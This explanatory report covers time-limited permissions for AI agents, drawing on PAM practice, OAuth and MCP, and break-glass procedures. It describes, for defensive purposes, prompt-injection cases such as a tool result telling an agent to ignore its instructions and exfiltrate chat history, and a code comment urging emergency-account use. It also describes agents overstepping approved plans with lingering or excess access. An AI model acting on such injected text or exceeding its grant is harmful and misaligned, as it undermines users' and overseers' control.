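# Just-in-time and expiring access for AI agents: how permission for a task is granted, limited and withdrawn

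## How an approved plan becomes permission to act

Just-in-time access is a security practice that gives a person or program a permission when a task requires it and removes it soon afterwards. Organisations developed it for human administrators, whose accounts can delete a database or open everyone's mail, and researchers are now adapting it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "send this email" that the software around the model can run. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs.

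That freedom makes an agent's permissions hard to set in advance. A conventional program makes only the requests its programmers wrote into it, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe an agent as a subject that "writes its own program", and it may rewrite that program halfway through the job. A common remedy is to have the agent write a plan for a person to approve before it acts. The approval settles what the agent may do, but usually not how long it keeps the ability to do it.

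### A running example: the failing build

In a fictional example, a developer's build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, has started failing. She asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent proposes a five-step plan, and she approves it.

| Step | Minutes | Tool calls | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the repository | 0–6 | 14 | Read access to the project's files |
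| 2. Edit two files | 6–12 | 12 | Write access to those files in a local copy |
| 3. Run tests | 12–20 | 8 | Permission to run the test command |
| 4. Push a branch | 20–22 | 2 | Write access to the shared repository |
| 5. Deploy to staging | 22–25 | 4 | Permission to deploy to staging |

The repository is the shared store of the project's code. Pushing a branch uploads the agent's changes there as a separate line of work. Staging is a copy of the live service used for testing. The run takes 25 minutes and 40 tool calls, and the agent needs push access for two of those minutes.

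### From approval to effect

After the developer approves the plan, several hand-overs must happen before the agent can create a new branch in the repository. They begin with principals, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose terms are still used, as the entities that receive authorizations and are therefore the units of accountability. The developer is a principal, and so is the agent if it has its own account. If the agent uses her login instead, the code-hosting service can identify only her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts five layers of principals in a typical deployment: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it recruits, and the tools.

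A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading a file rather than writing to it. A grant is a decision that a named agent may perform certain operations on certain resources under stated limits, for example that the build agent may write to one branch of one repository this afternoon. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish a grant from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation. The developer's click is an approval, and the issuer has to turn it into a grant. The issuer is a trusted component that decides on grants and hands out, renews and revokes the credentials for them. In many companies, it is the employee login system.

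A credential, such as a password, key, certificate or token, lets its holder exercise the grant. On the web it is often a bearer token, a string of characters that software attaches to each request. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a secret key. A cinema ticket with no name on it works the same way.

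OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one piece of software access to data in another without sharing a password. After the user approves, an authorization server (the issuer) supplies an access token, and the server that holds the data checks the token and answers the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, adopts these roles, with the agent's software presenting tokens and the tool server checking them. In OAuth documents, an "authorization grant" is the intermediate object that software exchanges for a token, whereas Zhou and Zhang use "grant" to mean the decision behind that object.

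In the example, the agent now calls the push tool, and its software sends the request with the token attached. The code-hosting service must establish who is asking (authentication) and whether that principal may do this particular thing (authorization). Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. If the request passes, the branch appears in the repository. This change in the world outside the agent is called the effect, and in other cases it may come some time after the check.

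The server at the end of the chain sometimes doesn't check the agent's credential, in which case the credential's expiry date has no effect. Authorization is optional in MCP. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement that reached 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that about 40 percent exposed their tools with no authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

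Even a sound check can enforce less than the person approved. Wei and Xiong trace a policy, "send summary S to Alice", which becomes a credential that means "may send mail", which becomes a test of whether the token is valid. Each component verifies something, and the restriction to Alice has disappeared between them. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a relation between sets. Let P be the effects that the approved policy permits, and E the effects that the credentials and checks actually let through. The system preserves the approval only if

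E ⊆ P.

Mail to Bob is in E but not in P, so the requirement fails even though the token is genuine. If the controls instead block something that P permits, they prevent useful work but don't break any restriction. For rules about order or running totals, Zhou and Zhang let both sets contain whole histories of actions rather than single effects.

Duration can drop out of the chain, just as Alice did. Suppose the developer understood the plan as "push once, after the tests pass", but the token grants write access to the repository. A second push an hour later is then in E but outside P, and the code-hosting service cannot distinguish it from the first.

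### Least privilege

The usual standard for judging a grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder ask that every program and every user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. For step 1 of the build plan, least privilege means read access only.

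The build plan calls for a push to one repository, but everyday credentials allow much more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, the code-hosting service. If an agent has a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope, roughly 40 tools are open to it, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all of the user's repositories as well as any that other people have shared with her.

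An agent's choice of plan determines which permissions are necessary, a difficulty the 1975 principle did not have to face. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing the same report: processing approved records on the local machine, or retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, but the grant is still wider than the task required. They propose that the agent first search for an adequate plan that fits within its current grant, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none. Agents do not reliably limit their permissions on their own, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that they often choose an over-privileged tool where a less privileged one would do.

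The principle also leaves open how long access should last. An agent that holds push access for all 25 minutes of a plan complies if "the job" means the whole plan, but has too much access for 23 of those minutes if it means the current step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) takes the narrower view. It observes that coding agents often receive broad tool access for an entire task when they need a given resource for only one part of it. For example, an agent that is changing a timeout setting may have to open a second source file for a few minutes, and its access to that file is justified only during those minutes. Lingering authority is permission that remains usable after the reason for granting it has gone.

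### How long an approval lasts

When users approve a plan, current coding agents give them little say over how long the resulting permission lasts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a planning mode that normally blocks edits until the user accepts a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, acceptance switches the session to another permission mode, a setting that determines which actions run without a prompt. The user can choose a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, or one in which she reviews each edit herself. None of the options expires after a set time or when the plan is complete. According to xAI's *Plan mode*, xAI's coding agent similarly returns to an earlier "auto" or "always-approve" setting once planning ends.

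When users approve a single action, they can choose how long the approval lasts, but only from a few broad options. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists "once", "for session" and "always" for its agent's tool calls. In Claude Code, an approval to modify files can last until the session ends, while choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that repository. Such a rule is convenient for a test command, but a rule for a push command could still apply months after the plan is finished.

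"Once" follows the work most closely, but it requires a prompt for every action with side effects. People may stop reading prompts that arrive so often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of prompts. Those users could have been clicking out of habit or carefully reviewing mostly harmless requests, but the figure does suggest that prompts stop few actions. Anthropic has moved toward automated review, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Such a check limits what the agent can do with a permission at a given moment but leaves the permission in place.

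All of these settings govern the agent's own program. The issuer separately sets the lifetime of the token behind the push tool, and that token can keep working after the session closes. MCP servers that run as local processes take their credentials from the machine's environment settings, where those credentials may have existed long before the plan and may remain long after it.

### What can use a permission that is still live

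Surplus time is a risk because the agent can use it for actions outside the approved plan. One possible cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a tool result containing instructions to ignore the agent's previous instructions and send the user's entire chat history to an outside site. The model may obey because it reads both instructions and data as text.

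In the build example, the planted line could be in a comment in a file that the agent opens at minute 3. If the agent already has push access, it can act on the line immediately. If push access starts at minute 20, the agent can't push before then, but the attack may still succeed because the comment remains in the model's context. A short grant limits how long an injected instruction could lead the agent to misuse its access, but other protection is still needed during that time.

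Del Rosario and colleagues recommend fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so that an injected instruction cannot add a step. The instruction can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to summarise a web report and email the result to the chief executive, the agent will deliver whatever the attacker wrote into the report. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. An agent repairing a broken build, for example, has to read the error before it knows which files to change. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the agent only the tool that the current step requires, so that an agent using a calculator to add up a total has no email tool for an attacker to exploit.

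Planning errors can cause harm without an attacker. The agent might misread the test results and push a broken fix, or finish early and delete old branches that it takes for clutter. Sub-agents add to the risk because, as Zhou and Zhang note, one can keep working after the main agent has changed the plan. In the build example, the push takes two of the 40 tool calls. If the agent has push access throughout, the other 38 calls don't need it, but any of them could misuse it.

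Someone who steals the agent's token can push from another computer, bypassing the permission prompts and automated reviewer in the agent's program. Jones and Hardt advise against putting bearer tokens in web addresses, because logs are likely to record the address, and anyone who reads the log can then use the token. The token's remaining life limits how long a thief can use it. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's specification lasts 3,600 seconds. If it were issued at the start of the build, it would still work for 35 minutes after the plan had finished.

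### Three ways for a grant to end

A grant's end condition is the event that terminates it. A time limit ends the grant at a set moment, and an action budget ends it after a set number of protected actions. A grant can also end on completion, when a trusted component signals that the step or plan that justified the grant is over.

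## Standing privileges and just-in-time elevation

Many grants have no end condition. They create standing privileges, permissions that stay usable whether or not a current task needs them. Software accounts often have such permissions because someone granted them for a recurring job and never had a reason to revoke them.

Whether a privilege is standing depends on how long it lasts, regardless of how much it allows. A backup program that can read only one folder has standing privilege if the permission lasts ten years, while an engineer who controls a company's entire cloud account for one minute does not. Restricting the backup program to fewer files would not shorten its access.

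Breadth determines how much damage a misuse can do, and duration determines how many chances there are for misuse. If misuse is equally likely at any minute, a rough measure of an agent's exposure is

exposure = Σ (severity of a permission × minutes it is live),

summed over all the agent's permissions. Suppose push access in the build example has a severity of 3. It contributes 75 if it is live for the whole 25-minute run, but only 6 if it is live for the two minutes of the push. Restricting it to one branch would reduce the severity instead.

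### How elevation works for administrators

Privileged access management (PAM) refers to the practices and tools used to control accounts that can do serious damage. Its main remedy for standing privilege is just-in-time elevation, which raises a principal's permissions on request, for a stated need, and lowers them again automatically.

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is a major system within Entra ID, the service many companies use to manage employee logins. Microsoft describes an older practice in which anyone an organisation assigned to an administrator role became a permanent administrator, with the role always active.

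Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) distinguishes between active and eligible role assignments. A person with an active assignment can use the role without any further step. A person with an eligible assignment must do something first, such as prove her identity, give a reason or obtain approval. Either type can be permanent or run between two dates, so someone can be permanently eligible for a role that she uses for only a few hours a year.

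If an employee occasionally manages the company's email, Microsoft suggests making her eligible for a role that covers email instead of a permanent Global Administrator with power over other services too. When she needs the role, she selects it from a list in Privileged Identity Management (PIM) and requests activation. PIM can require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on her phone. She can limit the role to particular resources, and she chooses how long it should last. The organisation sets the maximum, from 1 to 24 hours, according to *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, Microsoft's guide to roles on its cloud platform.

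She also types a reason for the request. An organisation can require a support ticket number, but PIM does not check the number against any ticketing system, so an invented one would be accepted.

Approval by another person is optional. An organisation that wants it must name at least one approver, and Microsoft recommends two. Approvers have 24 hours to respond, and organisations can't change this limit. If nobody responds in time, the employee must submit a new request. If the organisation doesn't require approval, the employee's own request activates the role. In one of Microsoft's sample requests, a user asks for a role for five hours and gives a one-sentence reason. The system returns "Granted", with the approval field empty.

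Activation adds the role to her existing account within seconds. The role applies to the whole account, so she could activate it on a company-managed laptop and then use it from an unmanaged one, unless the organisation has a separate rule against that. PIM keeps an audit history and sends notifications when someone activates a role. Some other PAM products record the session as video or a log of commands, so a reviewer can see what the person did with the role.

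When the time runs out, or when she deactivates the role herself, PIM removes it within seconds. She can't deactivate it in the first five minutes, however, even if she finishes sooner. Microsoft also warns that an application may have stored her role and continue to let her in. Removal can fail altogether. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a group owner whom PIM cannot remove until the group has another active owner. After 30 days of failed attempts, PIM stops trying and the temporary owner remains an owner.

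### Three ways to elevate

PIM raises the permissions of an account that already exists. Other PAM tools create a new account for each session, or place a gateway between the user and the system so that the user never sees the credential.

| Method | What happens when access begins | What remains afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary role membership | The issuer adds a role to the user's account | The account, without the role | Any program running under the account gains the role |
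| Account created for the session | The issuer creates an account and hands over its credential | Nothing, if deletion succeeds | The user can copy or leak the credential |
| Brokered session | A gateway logs in and relays the user's commands | The privileged account, whose credential the gateway keeps | The gateway is a valuable target |

Temporary role membership is risky when an agent runs under its user's login. If the developer in the build example activated an administrator role to repair a database, her coding agent could also use that role until her membership expired. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says agents with local user accounts are convenient for developers, but warns that they can impersonate the user and act with all of the user's access.

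An account created for the session gives the agent its own name in the logs. But the agent still receives a credential, and NIST notes that keys and tokens often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A brokered session avoids that leak. The build agent would ask the gateway to push a branch, and the gateway would attach the token itself. An attacker couldn't trick the model into revealing a token it had never seen, although an injected instruction could still lead it to request a harmful push. The gateway can inspect each request and end the session by refusing to relay more. But the organisation has to protect the gateway's store of credentials, which is a standing privilege.

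### Zero standing privileges

Some organisations aim for zero standing privileges, under which no account has a privileged permission between tasks and every use begins with a request. This goal cannot be fully met, because someone must be able to run the elevation system. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) prevents anyone from removing the last active Global Administrator, and organisations usually keep emergency accounts as well. Microsoft also notes that staff who manage the login policies behind PIM's activation checks can change or remove those checks, and recommends protecting their accounts as highly privileged.

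The right to request a role is a standing right. Microsoft says an eligible user has the same access as a permanent one, except that she doesn't need it all the time. A thief who takes over her account can therefore request the role too. Protection then depends on the checks between request and activation, such as a phone code that the thief lacks or an approver who calls her to ask why she needs the role.

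If the issuer approves every request automatically, an agent can hold a temporary role permanently in practice. For example, a script that requests a one-hour role again whenever it expires makes 24 requests a day and keeps the role for all 24 hours. This is still slightly better than an ordinary standing privilege, because every request leaves a record and an administrator can stop the cycle by withdrawing the agent's eligibility. But the time limit has little effect unless the issuer can also refuse a request, for instance when no approved plan is running.

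NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may come across an orphaned credential, one that no longer has an owner, and use it to gain more access. Removing standing privileges from the agent's own account does little to prevent this if the agent can read a file containing a forgotten administrator key.

### How much privilege is standing

Just-in-time access is not yet universal even for people. In August 2026 NIST reported that organisations had not put it, or the related principle of "least standing privilege", into practice everywhere. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* cites a 2025 survey from the identity-security industry, which sells products for this problem. The survey found that machine identities, the accounts and keys that software uses, outnumbered human ones by more than 80 to 1, and that nearly half had sensitive or privileged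 access. These figures suggest that software holds a large share of privileged access, but they don't show how much of that access is standing or unused.

Agents can quickly add to the number of standing privileges. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly to agents persist indefinitely and bypass any approval process. Without central control, these permissions accumulate as administrators add them case by case.

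### Where the human procedure fails for agents

In Microsoft's system, organisations can't replace an agent's standing privileges with eligible roles that the agent activates when needed, as administrators do. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, eligible assignments aren't available for applications or other software accounts, because software can't perform the activation steps.

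Microsoft instead offers agents access packages, which are bundles of group memberships, roles and permissions to use particular applications. An administrator decides who may request a package, who approves it and when it expires. The agent's software can request a package, as can its sponsor, the employee responsible for the agent. An administrator can also assign one directly. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, sponsors receive a warning before access expires, and an extension requires new approval. This could work for an agent that spends several weeks on a project, but it is too slow for a two-minute push.

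The activation steps are only part of the difficulty with agents. Elevation works well for administrators when requests are rare, the reasons are believable, approvers have time to read them and sessions last hours, and agents make all of these conditions harder to meet.

If a team runs the five-step build plan 100 times a day and the agent requests a separate grant for each step, the issuer receives 500 requests a day. An approver who spent one minute on each would need more than eight hours. Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at every tool call instead of a broad credential handed out at the start. At 40 calls per run, that would require 4,000 decisions a day, which only software could keep up with. A person can instead approve the plan once, and the issuer can compare each request with it. NIST mentions a similar idea, approved "flight plans" for agents, partly to reduce the fatigue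 that repeated prompts cause.

A typed reason for requesting access is weak evidence even from a person, but an employee who lies may lose her job, and an approver can question her. A language model can write a plausible reason for any request, including a request that an attacker planted in a file. The issuer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the user's original instruction, the approved plan or a verifiable ticket.

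Surapani and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's information came from, separately from who gave it authority. Suppose a comment in the repository leads the build agent to request a second deployment. The request looks valid in the record of authority, because the developer let the agent deploy to staging. But the issuer can refuse it, because the record of origins traces the request to a file, which carries no authority.

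PIM also gives approvers 24 hours to respond, but the whole build takes 25 minutes. If an approver responds after an hour, the agent has waited more than twice as long as the work takes. An organisation can instead have a person review the plan at the start and use fixed rules to settle the routine requests that follow. A person can still decide unusual requests, such as deploying to the live service instead of staging, where an hour's delay would probably do less harm than a mistake.

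Session length is the easiest assumption to check. The lowest maximum an organisation can set in PIM is one hour, which is 30 times the length of the two-minute push step. At the build's average pace of 1.6 tool calls a minute, an agent with a one-hour grant could make about 93 more calls in the remaining 58 minutes. Grants for agents need limits closer to the size of a step, set by time, number of actions or a signal that the step is over.

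Other parts of the procedure, such as a separate issuer, a narrow scope, automatic removal and a log of every grant, are as useful for software as for people. The harder problem is deciding which permissions to grant for a task when no person has time to consider each request.

### Computing permissions from the task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because adjusting an employee's access for every task would have taken too much staff time. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can decide its access for each one in milliseconds. Noyan tested whether a program could use that text to predict which permissions a task needs.

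Noyan's system grants a permission only if three components agree:

- A role ceiling lists everything that the user's department may ever use.
- A classifier, a small language model that Noyan trained for the purpose, reads the task description and predicts the permissions it requires.
- Fixed rules block dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows the department to do both.

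A language model generated 600 task descriptions for six departments of a fictional company. Each came with a label listing the minimum permissions the task needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

Each permission had a severity weight. Four had a weight of 3, eight had a weight of 2 and three had a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of

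4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

Noyan then measured how much of this total each method removed from an average task.

| Method | Severity-weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant all 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

The role ceiling removes little exposure because it can't distinguish between tasks within a department. The classifier removes 78.3 percent of the exposure that the role ceiling leaves in place. This is a more realistic comparison than the one with granting all 15 permissions, which is an easy baseline to beat.

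This measure also rewards removing permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. The last column shows the resulting denials. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should deny something necessary in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, here averaged over the 15 permissions. The classifier failed this standard at all six settings Noyan tried. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27 percent of tasks without something they needed.

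Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, six examples and no special training. It left 11 percent of tasks without all the permissions they needed, compared with 21 percent for the trained classifier at the same setting. However, it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the classifier.

Attackers can exploit permissions an agent doesn't need, but an agent without enough permissions has to ask for help or fail. If the build team's tasks resembled Noyan's, a 23 percent denial rate would interrupt 23 of its 100 daily runs. A human approver could handle those interruptions far more easily than 500 separate requests, though the team would notice the delays.

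Many of the unnecessary grants come from permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read the database accounts for 34 percent of the weighted excess. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect classifier would have to grant access to both or neither. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier.

The fixed rules removed nothing more while the classifier was working. Because they are meant as a backstop, Noyan also tested them without the classifier. In that test, the rules reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks.

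All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment didn't test the classifier under attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker can alter the task description. The training and test tasks also came from the same fictional company, and error rates could be higher in a real one.

Noyan's system limits which permissions an agent gets but does little to limit how long the agent keeps them. It chooses the permissions before the task begins. If the developer's instruction were "fix the build and deploy to staging", even a perfect classifier would grant push access at the start, though the agent might not need it until minute 20. Noyan suggests creating an agent for a single task and shutting it down when the task completes or times out. That would prevent access from outlasting the task, but the agent would still have push access before it needed it.

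### Official guidance on agent identity

NIST is considering the same questions as it develops its guidance on agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, began the work in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable when an organisation deploys it. They also ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or depend on the task. If an identity ended with the task, its permissions could end too, but a fixed identity would make it easier to track what an agent does over time.

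The planned project covers agents inside organisations, including agents that develop and deploy software, but not external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues intend it to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the proposal attracted more than 600 formal responses. The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") in place of "AI".

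NIST has been more definite about how to identify agents. Its August post advises organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the person or system that operates it. It also recommends credentials that are narrow in scope and work only with the intended service, and points out that short-lived agents need short-lived credentials. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it released *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

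The US National Security Agency recommends replacing long-lived secrets with short-lived credentials and using just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the access-control vendor Permit.io. The agency also tells developers to keep a registry of trusted agents and to deny access to any identity or key not in it.

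## Break-glass access

Just-in-time elevation needs a working issuer and often a person who can approve the request. Microsoft describes one way an organisation can lose both by accident. Suppose an organisation makes all its top administrator roles eligible, so that none is active, and requires approval for activation but names no approvers. Approval then falls by default to the active administrators. Because there are none, nobody can activate a role and the organisation is locked out.

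Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses normal approval, raises an alarm and leads to a review afterwards. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) traces the name to fire alarms with a glass cover that a person must break. An approver or a rule can refuse an ordinary elevation request before any harm occurs, but a person using break-glass access decides for herself. The main restraint on her is knowing that colleagues will find out and ask why. This restraint works only if somebody follows up the alarm and she has something to lose.

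### How organisations build it

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. This standing privilege is deliberate, and it reverses several of the usual rules. The credential must not expire, automated clean-up must not remove it for lack of use, and any login policy that could block the account must exempt it. Physical storage protects the credential in place of a time limit. For example, one account's security key, a small device that proves the holder's identity, might be kept in a fireproof safe, and the second account's key in a safe somewhere else.

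The accounts must also work when the normal login system doesn't. Microsoft advises against copying them from the company's employee directory, because a directory failure would disable them too. They should also use a different login method from the administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally confirm logins on their phones, a mobile network outage could lock them all out at once.

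Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in November and December 2025. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs, a dependency that had gone unnoticed. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had built backup authorization routes for 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 staff. Wider emergency access makes repairs faster, but it also gives more people a way around approval.

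In *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a separate procedure for each kind of failure, because staff are tempted to overuse a general one. AWS also tells organisations to create the emergency accounts and roles in advance, since the service that creates them may be down when they are needed. It still asks that a colleague or manager approve emergency access, with substitutes if the first approver is unavailable.

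*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that emergency accounts should have no standing permissions and should be used only to request temporary access, which several people must approve. This would give a thief less to steal, but it fails when the issuer or the approvers can't be reached, which is the situation Microsoft's emergency accounts are meant for. An organisation could require approval in emergencies where the issuer still works, and reserve the credentials in the safe for those where it doesn't.

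Every use should set off an alert. Microsoft's sample rule fires on any login to an emergency account. A review team then establishes whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks the logs to see what the person did. Microsoft also recommends a drill at least every 90 days. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends replacing the credentials just as often, and immediately after staff changes. Replacement is compatible with the rule against expiry because a person does it on purpose and the credential can't lapse unnoticed.

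Brucker and Petritsch list clean-up after use as the last step of the traditional procedure. Anyone who took a credential out of the safe may have copied it, so the team should replace it with a new one before closing the safe again.

eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires an emergency access procedure in US healthcare, under the current federal security rule for electronic health information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) gives the procedure's purpose as "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" and leaves the method to the organisation.

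### Overriding one rule at a time

An emergency account usually gives its user far more access than the emergency requires. Brucker and Petritsch propose building the override into the access rules instead, so that a person can use her own account to override a single refusal.

Their model compares policies by how much they allow. Policy p refines policy q, written p ⊑ q, if every sequence of actions that p allows is also allowed by q. Let r be the regular policy. An emergency level is then any policy e such that

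r ⊑ e and e ≠ r.

An emergency level allows everything the regular policy does, and more. An authorized person can switch these levels on and off. When a request arrives, the system checks the regular policy first and then the active emergency levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. It grants the request under the first policy that allows it.

That policy may carry obligations, such as recording the access in detail or asking the user to confirm it. If the system can't fulfil an obligation, it refuses the request. In the paper's example, patients normally control their own medical records, but an emergency level lets any user read any record, for instance to check a patient's medication. The system shows the user which rule she is about to override and the risks. By confirming, she indicates that she is "willing to accept the responsibilities in case of misuse".

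### What happens when overriding is easy

Hospitals have long given staff this kind of override, and many staff use it routinely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient records and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users had authorized themselves to open patient records, accessing roughly half of 100,000 records.

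Australia's national health record system has an emergency button that overrides restrictions set by patients. ANAO, the national audit office, found that monthly uses rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, as the system expanded to cover most of the population. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2 percent of cases, so most of the staff who pressed the button didn't need it. The agency that runs the system asked for an explanation of every use. Some providers never answered. Some answers pointed to possible breaches of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these to the privacy regulator.

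By 2022 the annual total had reached 6,557, or about 546 a month. OAIC, the privacy regulator, then surveyed clinics and pharmacies that, according to the system's logs, had used the button that year. Of the 222 that answered a question about the button, 145 said they had not used it. Fewer than 13 percent of respondents reviewed their access logs.

Staff may also override a control because the normal route is slow. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital medicine cabinets, links overrides to queues and to confusion about when overrides are allowed. When staff override a cabinet unnecessarily, they skip a pharmacist's check.

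Prompt review can change behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) covers 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patient records without permission. The centre sent 219 of them a warning email the same night. Only 4 of those (2 percent) did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no email (40 percent). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so knowing that someone had noticed seems to have been enough to deter them. These were ordinary privacy violations at one hospital rather than emergency overrides, but the knowledge that access is reviewed is supposed to deter misuse in both cases.

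### Should an agent hold break-glass access?

The case for giving an agent emergency access is strongest at night, when it may find the cause of a service failure before an engineer is online. An agent may also need emergency access to finish or undo work if its grant expires partway through. For example, if the grant expires when an agent has moved half of a database's tables to a new format, and the agent can neither finish nor undo the change, the database may be less usable than before the agent started.

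The first objection to break-glass access for agents is that it relies on the prospect of a later review, rather than prior approval, to deter misuse. An agent has no job or licence to lose. A review may lead its owners to reconfigure it or withdraw its access, but that affects later runs, and there is little reason to expect the prospect to restrain the agent during the current one. The organisation can discipline the employee responsible for the agent, though she may have been asleep when it acted.

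Alarms also come too late for software agents. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to an alert, an agent working at the build example's average of 1.6 tool calls a minute could make 24 calls in that time. An agent that treated every refusal as an obstacle to its task could also make overrides as routine as they became in hospitals, and more quickly.

Prompt injection could trick an agent into using emergency access, a problem human administrators rarely face. For example, an attacker could write in a code comment that the live service is down and that the agent must use its emergency account to restore it. A person would probably check the service or ask a colleague, but an agent may act on the comment. The agent's own judgement is therefore a weak basis for emergency access, just as its typed reasons are a weak basis for ordinary elevation.

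David Chadwick contrasts two approaches in OASIS's *Break the Glass policies* (2009), a mailing-list discussion among people working on access-control standards. In the usual approach, the user decides to override, while in a US Defense Department model, a system component evaluates the need. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to health records. The system looks for verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the records relevant to it. For a software agent, the evidence could come from a monitoring service that the agent can read but not alter. An attacker could still cause a real outage to satisfy the check, so the access granted should be narrow.

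Two recent designs keep full break-glass access away from agents. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a human operator signs each emergency request. A broker checks the signature against administrative keys and carries out the change only if a separate emergency policy allows it. The agents cannot access the emergency credentials. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, refuses ordinary actions whenever its checks fail or break down. It does allow advance authorization of a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

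The robot's list of emergency actions is a better model for agents than an administrator's emergency account. Most of the actions stop the robot, so an attacker who triggers one by deception can do little more than interrupt its work. A software agent could have permission to pause its work, undo its last change and call an engineer. Any broader emergency access should require a person's approval.

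### Stopping an agent when the issuer is down

People also need break-glass access to stop agents and repair what they have done. Surapani and colleagues argue that human oversight requires revocation that takes effect in the middle of a workflow and a checkpoint that can block a call, neither of which a consent screen at the start provides.

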